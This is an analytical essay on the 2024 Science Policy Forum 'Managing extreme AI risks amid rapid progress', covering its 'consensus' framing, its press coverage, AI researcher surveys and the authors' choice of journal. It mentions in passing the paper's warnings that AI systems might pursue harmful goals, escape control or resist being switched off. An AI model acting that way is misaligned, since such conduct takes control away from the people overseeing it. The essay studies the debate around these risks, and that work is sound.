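*Science* also printed a one-sentence summary, which neither preprint had: "Preparation requires technical research and development, as well as adaptive, proactive governance." The abstract ends with a similar phrase, but puts "proactive" before "adaptive", so whoever wrote the summary was probably condensing the abstract.

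That sentence reached readers who never saw the rest. The Hebrew University's catalogue entry for *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* uses it as the subtitle and again in place of the abstract. Someone who finds the article there learns what it recommends, but not what dangers it warns of or that other experts disagree with it.

### "Consensus" in the abstract

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" is described as a "short commentary" in the abstract of one early copy from October 2023, and as a "short consensus paper" in the file on arXiv. The November version and the version that Bengio and colleagues posted on arXiv after publication kept the second label, but the published abstract has neither.

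| Text | The authors' label | What they wrote about agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|
| November version | "short consensus paper" | Nothing in the abstract |
| Author's version | "short consensus paper" | No consensus on how exactly the risks arise or how to manage them |
| *Science* text | None | No consensus on how to manage the risks |

Removing the "consensus" label made the article more modest. The two uses of "consensus" in the author's version are compatible, since 25 people can agree on a plan that their field has not accepted, but they look odd together in one short abstract, and a careful editor might well have removed one.

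The other cut, which removed the admission that experts disagree about how the risks arise, had the opposite effect. That disagreement is about whether AI systems would pursue harmful goals and escape control, which is the most disputed part of the argument. Without the admission, the published abstract reads as if experts agreed on the danger and disagreed only about how to respond.

Both cuts were probably late, because the author's version is the closest public text to the manuscript that the journal accepted. The reference list is consistent with this. The sentence about the lack of consensus begins with earlier warnings of extreme risks, and in *Science* it cites the 2023 statement on extinction, which someone consulted on 1 May. Under the rule for assigning causes, though, the origin of both changes is still unknown. An editor or the few authors who finished the text could have made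 them.

In other ways the published abstract is bolder than the old one. The November version offered "urgent priorities", while the *Science* version offers "a comprehensive plan". "Comprehensive" is a generous description of a four-page article that leaves open how much risk is acceptable and how wide a safety margin should be. The article also says that "many experts" expect rapid, transformative progress but gives no number, so "many" could mean most of the field or a sizeable minority.

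The body of the *Science* article never uses the word "consensus". It refers instead to "disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines", and it recommends automatic triggers and safety cases partly because people who disagree about the future of AI could still support them. Its authors would have had less need for that argument if they had thought the field was united.

### How the label came back

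AAAS, the journal's publisher, described the article accurately apart from one mistake about budgets. Its press release, which appears on the Scimex page *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, introduced the article as a Policy Forum by Bengio and colleagues and repeated that there was a lack of consensus about managing the risks. Scimex, a website that supplies science news to journalists, put the same point near the top of its own summary. The press release wrongly said that companies should spend at least a third of "their budgets" on these problems. Bengio and colleagues had asked for a third of AI research and development budgets, which for a large technology company is a much smaller sum.

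The University of Oxford's release of 20 May called the article an "expert consensus paper" and did not mention that it was a Policy Forum. Stuart Russell said in the release, "This is a consensus paper by leading experts". *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024), from the Vector Institute in Toronto, called it a consensus paper twice. Both institutions employed some of the authors, including five at Vector, and had an interest in making the article look important.

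The most likely explanation is that the authors had never dropped the label. It was still in the version they posted on arXiv two days after publication, so a university press office working from their material would have found it there. Some of the publicity also reused quotes from the previous autumn. Russell's remark that advanced AI systems "are not toys" had already appeared in Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage*, a report on the October preprint, and his comparison with sandwich shops was from the same month. AAAS, by contrast, was publicising an article in its own journal and knew what kind of article it was.

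Oxford also claimed that such a large and international group of experts had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers about the risks of advanced AI. This is true only if it means agreement on a detailed list of policies and if the preprint and the article count as one paper. Twenty-four of the 25 had already agreed on most of the same priorities in the October preprint. The May 2023 statement on extinction had far more signatories, although it was a single sentence and proposed no measures.

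Some of Oxford's press release is stronger than the article. The article says that unchecked progress "could culminate" in the extinction of humanity and gives no probability, while the release says there is "a very real chance" of this.

A University of Oxford press release dated 20 May attributed a passage about robot soldiers, killer drones and AI systems that resist being switched off to Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia. A second version, dated 21 May, attributed the same passage to Jan Brauner. The second version quotes only two co-authors, Brauner and Philip Torr, both from Oxford, so the press office had probably adapted it for a local audience. It also quotes Brauner as saying that "pushing capabilities is not enough", which is nearly a sentence from the article. Someone seems to have prepared quotations for several authors to use, so the passage is weak evidence of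 what either Clune or Brauner would have said unprompted.

### The news before the Seoul summit

The article came out one day before the AI Seoul Summit, much as the preprint had preceded the Bletchley summit. Oxford's release mentioned the Seoul summit in its headline and quoted Torr as saying it was time to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Tony Gaffney, head of the Vector Institute, said the recommendations would be "on the table" at a forum he was to attend in South Korea.

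One day left very little time to change anything governments had already negotiated, but the timing suited the press. LBC's *World leaders need to ‘get serious’ about AI* (2024), a Press Association report on the website of a British radio station, appeared shortly before three in the morning on 21 May. It contrasted the position of the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, with that of experts who thought governments were moving too slowly. Sunak was to call managing AI risks one of the "most profound responsibilities" of governments.

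LBC's report repeated Oxford's phrase "expert consensus paper", as did The Star's *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk* (2024), in Malaysia, and the Irish Examiner's *Experts warn world leaders to 'get serious' about risks of AI*. All three begin with almost the same words, so they are copies of one agency report, and none of the outlets had judged for itself whether there was a consensus. LBC's copy also repeats the plural "Nobel laureates" from Oxford's release.

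The Press Association described the authors as 25 of the world's leading scientists in AI, much as Oxford had in its opening paragraph. At least five of them came from history, psychology, law or public policy. Dazed, a British style magazine, more accurately called them "25 academics and experts in the field". It also quoted the abstract's sentence about the lack of consensus, so at least one reporter had read beyond the university's summary.

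Towards the end, LBC's article partly corrects the claim of consensus. It describes the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The experts who wrote it found no universal agreement on how AI would develop or on the likelihood of extreme risks such as losing control of the technology. Bengio chaired that report, so within a few days he had put his name to a plan for dealing with extreme risks and to a document recording that experts disagreed about how likely they were. The two are consistent, but together they make "expert consensus" a poor summary of his position.

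### What agreement among 25 authors shows

Co-authors nearly always agree in public, because anyone who disagrees can decline to sign. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and only 50 of them accept a certain argument. An organiser who knew whom to ask could recruit 25 of those 50 and publish a unanimous paper, even though 95 percent of the field did not accept its argument.

How the organisers chose the authors therefore matters, but neither the article nor Oxford's release explains it. They don't mention any nomination process or vote, or say whether anyone invited people with other views. The best clue is JanB's forum comment from October, which suggests that the organisers wanted senior people from several countries who were independent of the companies. It would help to know how many they asked and how many refused.

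Oxford's list of notable co-authors gives a similar impression. It includes the world's most-cited computer scientist (Hinton) and China's first Turing Award winner (Yao), and ends with an unnamed group, "several researchers in AI safety". This order makes sense for persuading outsiders, who expect safety researchers to worry about safety.

The list of names is good evidence that serious concern about AI was not confined to a small circle of specialists. The people on it have reputations to lose, and several made them in fields far from AI safety. Pieter Abbeel had not signed the earlier open letters but signed this paper. Akash, who posted extracts from the article in *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, was about right on how much the names should count. He mentioned the "very respectable cast of authors" because it would affect how policymakers read the article, and added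 that it should not affect anyone's view of whether the claims were true.

The authors also agreed on less than the label suggests. In Oxford's release, Clune said that a breakthrough leading to rapidly self-improving AI "could happen any month". In the article, they only ask readers to take seriously the possibility of very powerful systems within this decade or the next, which someone who thinks Clune is quite wrong could also accept. Harari spoke of the "extinction of the smartest", while Torr said that the benefits of AI would probably outweigh the downsides if people were careful, and that one of his biggest immediate worries was a totalitarian state with complete control over society.

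They differed over remedies too. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto wanted international agreements to restrict the development and use of AI, as with nuclear weapons. Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg stressed that researchers should still be able to work easily on less capable open-source systems. The article is compatible with both views, since it proposes strict rules for a few frontier systems and light ones for the rest. In most joint statements, the authors settle on wording that everyone can sign, which is usually milder than what some of them believe. In this case they may not even have approved the last edits as a group.

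### What AI researchers at large think

The best recent evidence on the field as a whole comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI-related papers on arXiv since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses. The survey opened on 20 June 2024, a month after the *Science* article came out.

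They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", let people answer in their own words and sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3 percent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). On a separate question, 87 percent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater.

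This is strong evidence that AI researchers in general don't share the priorities in the article's new title, but weaker evidence that they reject its argument. A further 4 percent named alignment and control, which is another term for the article's central concern, so up to 7 percent were most worried about something close to it. The article also warns of crime and mass manipulation, which overlap with the most common answers. And asking people about their greatest worry doesn't show how seriously they take the others. A person can think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is already happening.

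An earlier survey suggests that quite a few researchers do hold a view like that. In 2023 the organisation AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 percent or more.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey because AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge of the future. They have a point. Someone who improves image recognition has no special insight into the fate of humanity, and people asked for a percentage can give one without having a settled opinion. But their own question has the opposite bias, because allowing only one worry favours familiar harms over unlikely disasters. Neither question measures whether researchers would support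 the article's case for preparing early, which holds even if the danger is fairly improbable.

The response rate is also a problem. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from about 4.3 percent of those invited. People with strong views on AI risk may have been more likely to answer, or people tired of the subject less likely, and nobody knows which way this moved the results. The survey was only in English, and just 8 percent of those who gave a country worked in China.

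O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three other relevant surveys. One is by Bao and colleagues, one is of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and one is by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry |
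| AI Impacts | 2,778 AI researchers | 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction |
| Bao and colleagues | 2,352 AI scientists | 40.9 percent saw both high risks and high benefits |
| AAAI | 475 members | 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence |
| Pew Research Center | 1,013 AI experts | Like the public, they wanted more regulation |

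The level of agreement varies by claim. Support for more regulation seems widespread, and the largest group in the survey by Bao and colleagues saw both high risks and high benefits, much as the article does. The AAAI result is harder to reconcile with the article's forecast, although companies may find new methods, and opinions may have changed since the survey. Many researchers consider catastrophe a real possibility, but very few name it as their main concern.

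None of these results shows whether researchers favour the plan's proposals, such as safety cases, automatic triggers or spending a third of AI research budgets on safety. The expert survey of May 2023 that TIME's reporter seems to have had in mind found support for several similar policies, but that is far from a consensus in the field. The published abstract, which mentions a "lack of consensus about how to manage" the risks, is closer to the evidence than the press releases are. The wording in the author's version is closer still, because it also mentions disagreement about how the risks arise.

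### Whose worries should count

O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate, among them technology leaders and prominent scientists, and that most people who work on AI are seldom heard. They think the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term dangers ahead of more immediate harms that affect people unequally. They want researchers and policymakers to concentrate on risks that already worry the public. They are criticizing the wider debate, but an article by 25 eminent authors, promoted with a list of their distinctions, is a clear example of what they describe.

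The authors had already answered part of this. Clune said in Oxford's release that the risks were "not necessarily long-term", because AI was advancing so quickly that its abilities two or three years ahead were hard to predict. The preprint had also pointed out that present and future harms share remedies. O'Donovan and colleagues could fairly reply that attention is limited even if the remedies overlap, and that discussing extinction at a summit leaves less time for disinformation.

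Neither answer deals with the complaint about prominence. One possible defence is that a field can be wrong about a danger that few of its members have thought much about. Most of the people in the London survey work on other problems, so their top worries do not show whether a very capable system could escape human control. That defence is reasonable, but it treats the warning as a minority view, so anyone who relies on it has to give up the suggestion that the experts as a whole agree.

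## Why the authors went to a general-science journal

By the end of 2023, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" was already free for officials, reporters and other researchers to read. The authors still spent months turning it into a four-page article for *Science*. Machine learning researchers seldom need a general-science journal, since they publish mainly at conferences and read one another's preprints within days. Publication in *Science* also could not show that the field agreed with the article, though much of the publicity later claimed this agreement. The authors must have expected some other benefit.

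### What the authors said about the choice

None of the authors is known to have explained why they chose *Science*. JanB's announcement consists of the author list, the abstract and a link. The eight co-authors quoted in the University of Oxford's press release talked about dangers, budgets and regulation but didn't mention the journal. Press officers rarely ask researchers why they picked a journal, so the lack of an explanation doesn't suggest a hidden motive.

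The quotations show that the authors wanted to persuade both governments and AI researchers. Stuart Russell said the paper called for strict government regulation instead of voluntary codes written by industry. Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher at Berkeley, wanted people to "unite and reorient towards advancing AI responsibly", and Frank Hutter hoped that the right incentives would turn the research community towards safety. Most of the article's demands are for governments and companies, but its research section ends with the demand that the problems it describes "must become central to our field". AI researchers would have read the preprint anyway, so if *Science* offered something extra, it was mainly a way to reach officials and scholars in other subjects.

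Daniel Roy, the Vector Institute's research director, came closest to saying what publication was worth when he called the article "scholarship" that would give the talks in Seoul "a firm foundation". The institute's announcement described the preprint as "an earlier draft", although the authors had released it as a finished paper and it had made international news. Roy was not a co-author, so his remark is not direct evidence of the authors' motives, but it does show that a largely unchanged argument gained standing with at least some of their employers once a journal had published it.

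The motives discussed below are therefore inferences from the authors' careers, the journal's rules and what the authors later did with the article.

### Readers outside machine learning

The two organisers, Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, had used *Science* to reach governments before. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, which they and their colleagues published there in December 2020, estimated how well public measures had slowed the spread of the virus. Ministers and their advisers were the people who most needed its results. Three years later, Brauner and Mindermann again had a message for governments, and they knew that officials and journalists paid attention to the journal.

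Both men describe their work partly by its effect on officials. Sören Mindermann's biography on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's website mentions newspaper coverage, citations by ministers and research incorporated into national legislation. Brauner's 2024 biography mentions citations in federal bills and presentations at the UK Cabinet Office. Neither biography ties these successes to the paper on AI risks, but they make it likely that the organisers considered officials when they chose where to publish.

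The authors also had few alternatives. Ruhl and colleagues point out that many fields have no journal of their own that accepts policy writing, so their researchers have to use general venues such as Policy Forum. AI is a partial exception. Two of the co-authors, Tegan Maharaj and David Krueger, had helped write a paper on harms from increasingly autonomous systems for a 2023 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. But most people who follow that conference already work on AI, and the group included a psychologist, a historian and specialists in law and public policy, who share no specialist venue with computer scientists. *Science* is one of the few journals that all 25 authors and their readers would have recognised.

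### An outside check and a fixed text

Peer review gives readers a reason to trust a paper besides its authors' reputations. This paper's argument rests heavily on those reputations, so peer review would have been sensible to want, but it is less clear that the intended readers demanded it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the international report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chairs selects its evidence. The report's 96 experts may use work that hasn't been peer-reviewed if they judge it to be original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. The November preprint could have met that standard as it stood.

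The journal process gave readers one safeguard, the statement of competing interests. In the author's version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the statement lists Jeff Clune as a senior research adviser to Google DeepMind and notes that Anca Dragan joined the company after the group had written the manuscript. Google DeepMind develops frontier systems, so these are closer ties to the companies that would be regulated under the paper's proposals than most of the others on the list. Clune's entry has no start date, and his role may have begun after the October release, but readers of the final text can take the connection into account either way.

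A citable record is a weaker motive. Scholars could already cite the preprint, and the authors often cite preprints themselves. In the author's version, 35 of the 95 references have arXiv numbers, while two are to articles in *Science*. Unlike an arXiv entry, a journal article keeps one title and one fixed wording. This helps a civil servant who has to cite it in a footnote, but it hardly justifies half a year's work by itself.

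### Publicity and academic credit

The authors had already got into the newspapers in October, with a website and a summit but no help from a journal's press office. In May, much of the coverage followed Oxford's press release rather than the journal's. The journal probably contributed to the publicity more indirectly. Universities routinely announce a new article in *Science*, but few would issue a press release because some of their staff had revised a preprint. Publication gave several press offices a reason to promote much the same argument a second time.

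Academic credit was far more useful to some members of the group than to others. Another publication could do little for Geoffrey Hinton or Andrew Yao. Brauner was still a doctoral student in the autumn of 2024, and his biography lists *Science* first among six outlets, ahead of three machine-learning conferences. As organisers, he and Mindermann probably had the most influence over the choice of venue, and they also had the most to gain from it. However, both already had a paper in *Science* from the pandemic, so another would add less to their records.

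The authors' employers claimed credit too. The Vector Institute said the paper showcased Canada's "unparalleled" expertise. The research organisation RAND, where Brauner and Ashwin Acharya had positions, lists *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* among the works its researchers published elsewhere. This is weak evidence of why the authors chose a general-science journal, because institutions list nearly everything their staff publish.

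### Protection from the charge of advocacy

In October several reporters had called the paper an open letter, grouping it with petitions that carry thousands of signatures. An article in *Science* is much harder to mistake for a petition. Ruhl and colleagues say one attraction of *Science*'s Policy Forum is that scientists can write about policy there "without fear of being labeled as compromising their scientific standards and integrity".

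The authors wanted to recommend licences, liability and a power to halt development, and editors at a specialist journal might have told them to keep to the science. Policy Forum let them argue openly for these measures, and the journal's reputation gave their proposals credibility. This opportunity and the wish to reach officials are the most convincing of the inferred motives.

The arrangement is less good for readers. People who know *Science* well will recognise a Policy Forum as a place for opinion, but most people know only that the journal publishes important discoveries. They may assume that its reviewers confirmed the forecast of very powerful AI within this decade or the next. Reviewers can judge whether such a forecast is reasonable and fairly stated, but they can't confirm it.

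### How the journal's name reached Parliament

*How do we manage the risks from advanced AI systems* (Brauner, 2024) is a good example of the *Science* paper's use with legislators. It presented the group's proposals in the autumn of 2024 in *Science in Parliament*, a magazine about science for British parliamentarians. The introduction, which refers to Brauner in the third person and is presumably by the magazine's editors, describes the underlying paper as the work of "an international consensus of global experts for the journal Science" and says that the article quotes from it. The only reference at the end is to the *Science* text.

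Much of the wording of Brauner's magazine article comes from the preprint. He opens with GPT-2's inability to count to ten, a passage that the *Science* version omits. He then describes what AI can do "only four years later", which was right in October 2023 but a year out of date when the magazine appeared. He mentions 22 colleagues, which matches the preprint's 24 authors minus himself and Mindermann, but the journal article has 25 authors. His list of risks also includes "rapid job displacement", as the policy supplement did. However, his sections on safety cases and on liability for unpredictable systems follow the *Science* version. Most likely he updated a summary from the previous autumn.

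In his statement to legislators, Brauner reuses some passages that the authors had changed for *Science*. He writes that "no one currently knows" how to align AI reliably with complex values, and he keeps the preprint's "even" in his warning of extinction. He also writes that advanced autonomous systems "will have strong skills" in hacking and deception and will therefore be much harder to control than computer worms, which is a firmer forecast than the journal's. Reusing his own group's sentences is not dishonest, and the main recommendations are the same in every version.

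A member of Parliament had no practical way to notice any of this. The introduction and the footnote both refer to *Science*, so a busy reader would take the whole article as a summary of what the journal had published. Much as the authors might have hoped, the journal's name gave outsiders a reason to take the argument seriously, but it also lent credibility to sentences that had never appeared in the journal.

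### How Policy Forums engage with policy

Ruhl and colleagues wanted to know how far scientists go when they write about policy. They read all 220 Policy Forums that *Science* published from 2011 to 2015 and checked each for three features:

- a clear position or proposal on a specific policy,
- specific people or institutions that should act,
- specific actions that would put the proposal into effect.

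They rated an article "high" if it made a proposal and specified both the actors and the actions, "medium" if it made a proposal but left either the actors or the actions vague, and "low" if it made no proposal. A paper on rewards for blood donors rated high because it proposed specific actions for the World Health Organization. One on methane leaks from natural gas systems rated medium because it listed specific actions but not who should take them.

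Although the section was devoted to policy, just over 40 percent of the articles rated low, meaning they recommended no particular policy. Almost 33 percent rated medium, and just under 27 percent rated high, meaning they recommended actions to identifiable people.

The articles with the most specific advice also received the fewest citations from other scientists. Articles rated high for specificity averaged a little over 100 citations, those rated medium 200, and those rated low more than 250. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), though it remained when Ruhl and colleagues allowed for a few extremely popular articles. They suggest that other scientists find less to use in a detailed policy proposal than in a paper about a finding or a method. Law journals cited the average article less than once, too rarely to close the gap.

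The paper's long list of demands on governments is weak evidence that Brauner and Mindermann did not mainly want academic citations.

Applying the three criteria to the paper on AI risks shows how much the journal route changed it as policy advice.

| Criterion | October version | Author's version |
|---|---|---|
| Specific proposal | Met: for example, a third of AI research budgets for safety | Met: the same demand, plus safety cases and automatic triggers |
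| Specific actors | Partly met: large technology companies, public funders, regulators, governments | Partly met: the same groups, plus outside auditors |
| Specific actions | Mostly met: register models, report incidents, license and pause development | Met: more detail, such as on-site access for auditors from the start of development |

The rating depends on what counts as a specific actor. "Major tech companies" is fairly clear, because those companies know who they are, but a minister in Ottawa or an official in Brussels can't tell which tasks belong to whom when the text says only "governments" and "regulators". The author's version names China, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, but only to credit them for what they had already done. A lenient judge could rate both texts high, but medium seems fairer because the study's example of a high rating contained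 instructions for one named organisation.

The two versions get the same rating on either reading. During the journal process, the authors made their proposed actions more precise but left the actors as general as before. Oxford's press release was more specific about the actors than the article, naming the US AI Safety Institute as an example of an underfunded agency.

The plan is vague probably because its authors, who came from about seven countries and included four working in China, could hardly sign a text that told the US Congress which agency to fund. A plan for every government is easier to agree on and can be used in more countries, but someone in each country then has to turn it into a bill.

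Two of the study's other measures support the same conclusion. Laws, government documents and other policy sources made up more than a third of the references in high-rated articles, just under 25 percent in medium-rated ones and 12 percent in low-rated ones. In the author's version of the paper, about 16 of the 95 references, or a sixth, are clearly policy sources. Including another eight or so policy proposals released as preprints brings the share to about a quarter. The printed article has a shorter reference list, so its share might be different.

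The authors also had weaker ties to law and policy than the usual contributors. In the study, between 31 and 39 percent of affiliations were with law departments, government agencies, advocacy groups and similar bodies. On the title page of the author's version, six of the 25 people have an affiliation that plausibly fits: Gillian Hadfield, Lan Xue, Qiqi Gao, Daniel Kahneman (through Princeton's school of public affairs), Acharya and Brauner. Ruhl and colleagues think that highly specific advice is hard to write without close help from such people, which may be another reason why the paper says much more about what should happen than about who should do it.

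These ratings don't measure influence. Ruhl and colleagues stress that a high-rated article is not necessarily more likely to lead to government action, and that they don't know how much Policy Forum matters to policymakers. A minister might be persuaded by a vague article without ever reading a more precise one.

### What the journal route cost

*Science* published the article 209 days after Bengio and colleagues first released the preprint. The preprint stayed online throughout, so readers had the basic warning and waited only for the improvements. Anyone drafting AI rules that winter could read that developers should show their risks to be acceptable, but not how a safety case would show this, what access auditors need, or why tests can't rule out dangerous abilities.

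The authors would have needed some of the delay to write a better paper in any case, but the journal added to it. If the forum account of Kahneman's approval is right, a reviewed manuscript existed by 27 March 2024, at least 54 days before the public could see it. The authors might have posted an updated manuscript sooner, but the publisher's warning about prior publication, which Sherpa Romeo lists, gave them good reason not to.

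They also gave up space for references and for their reply to people who think talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. The author's version on arXiv has the full reply, so only people who read just the journal version miss it.

The last drawback is the limit on redistribution. Anyone can download the author's version, but only for personal use and "not for redistribution", according to a notice on its first page. Because the publisher holds an exclusive licence, a campaign group would need permission to print the article in a briefing pack for legislators, though not to link to it. The restriction is slightly perverse for a text that its authors wanted every government to read, though it would hardly matter for an ordinary research paper.

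### Similar papers and their routes

Several of the authors had recently written about the same problems with other people, and they did not always go to a journal.

| Paper | Date | Form in which the author's version cites it | Shared authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation for extreme risks | May 2023 | Preprint | Bengio |
| Frontier AI regulation | July 2023 | Preprint | Hadfield |
| Regulating advanced artificial agents | April 2024 | Article in *Science* | Bengio, Hadfield, Russell |

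Both 2023 preprints were influential without being published in a journal. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" supplies the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities, and the author's version cites it in three places, including the proposal for if-then commitments. The printed article keeps a numbered reference there, so the authors probably used one of their 15 reference slots for a preprint. "Frontier AI regulation" supports the argument that the strictest rules should apply to the few most capable systems. At least the article's authors, and apparently the journal's editors, considered both papers fit to cite without a journal version.

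Bommasani also treats the two kinds of publication alike. His examples of policy papers in which experts from several institutions reached some agreement include both "Frontier AI regulation" and the *Science* article. But he is an AI researcher at Stanford, and researchers are used to preprints. An official who has never heard of arXiv might well see a difference.

"Regulating advanced artificial agents", which had five authors, appeared in *Science* about six weeks before the paper on AI risks, in the same volume. The journal's editors were therefore interested in strict regulation of AI at the time and didn't require 25 authors. Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, who co-wrote both papers, seem to have seen the journal by then as a natural place for arguments about regulation. But because Bengio and Russell were already well known, the example doesn't show whether *Science* would have accepted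 a similar paper from unknown authors.

### What can be measured

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* had 232 citations in Scopus, a large database of scholarly literature, at the end of May 2026, according to the Hebrew University's catalogue. That is roughly 115 a year. The total is more than twice the average for the high-rated Policy Forums that Ruhl and colleagues studied, although those articles had been out for longer when their citations were counted. The comparison favours the paper, because AI has become a huge field with many new papers that could cite it. One conference alone, NeurIPS, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, according to Bommasani.

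The citation count doesn't measure what the journal added. Some of the 232 citing works would presumably have cited the preprint if the article had never appeared. Other works may cite only the preprint and be missing from the count. Counting citations of each version separately would be of limited help, since all three arXiv versions share one entry and people rarely say which version they read.

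Citations in laws, parliamentary hearings and government reports would be closer to what the authors wanted. But even if these doubled after 20 May 2024, publication in the journal might not be the reason. The Seoul summit opened on 21 May, governments were paying more attention to AI every month, and the later text had better proposals, any of which could explain the increase.

The authors' fame is the hardest factor to separate from the effect of the journal. A fair test would compare two similar papers by equally well-known people, with only one published in *Science*, or the same paper under famous and unknown names. Neither comparison exists. The nearest substitute is the October release, which suggests that fame alone drew a lot of attention, because Reuters, TIME and The Guardian covered the preprint without help from any journal. Hinton and Bengio would also have found readers in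 May without *Science*. It is less clear whether those readers would have included people who distrust anything not published in a journal, for whom publication in *Science* would have made the most difference.

### The proposal to give the task to a conference

Bommasani thinks that no existing institution can establish what AI researchers agree on about policy. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming consensus. In his view, evidence is plentiful and Bengio's international report summarises it well. By consensus he means general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He wants NeurIPS, which had more than 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024, to form that consensus.

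He names the *Science* article among the papers that made "inroads towards consensus" within small coalitions of experts, but says that such papers can't replace a large, organised process that is both legitimate and credible. To be legitimate, the process has to draw on real expertise and let scientists take part easily. To be credible, it has to rest on evidence and be free from outside pressure. The *Science* article drew on real expertise, but other researchers could join only if the organisers invited them. Peer review could not have fixed this, because reviewers assess a manuscript and don't decide who writes it.

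The proposal is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors, considering geography, gender and discipline. The authors then meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and the published comments preserve the dissent.

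A process like that would have been valuable for the paper's most disputed claim, that AI systems might pursue harmful goals and escape control. Readers could have learned how many experts accepted each step of the argument and how likely they thought it was, instead of seeing a single "consensus" label.

An IPCC-style process would also have been far too slow for the Bletchley summit. The IPCC has produced six assessment reports in 37 years, while Brauner and his colleagues had a text ready eight days before the summit. A small group can warn early because it doesn't have to wait for everyone else, and a warning about a fast-moving technology loses much of its value if it takes five years. Bommasani proposes starting with small pilots, though, which could be quicker.

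Industry influence is a more serious difficulty. Companies employ many NeurIPS attendees, hold positions in the conference's leadership and provide much of its funding. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this influence in much the same way it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside for one paper. A large share of the field has a conflict over whether frontier developers should need a licence, and a consensus that excluded all of them would no longer represent the field. The 25 authors had fewer such ties, which is one advantage of a small group that chooses its own members.

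Much of the article's advice is also about law. Researchers at a machine-learning meeting could say with authority whether current tests can rule out dangerous abilities, but most would have no special competence on how courts should divide liability between a developer and an owner. Hadfield, Xue and Gao would be a small minority at such a meeting.
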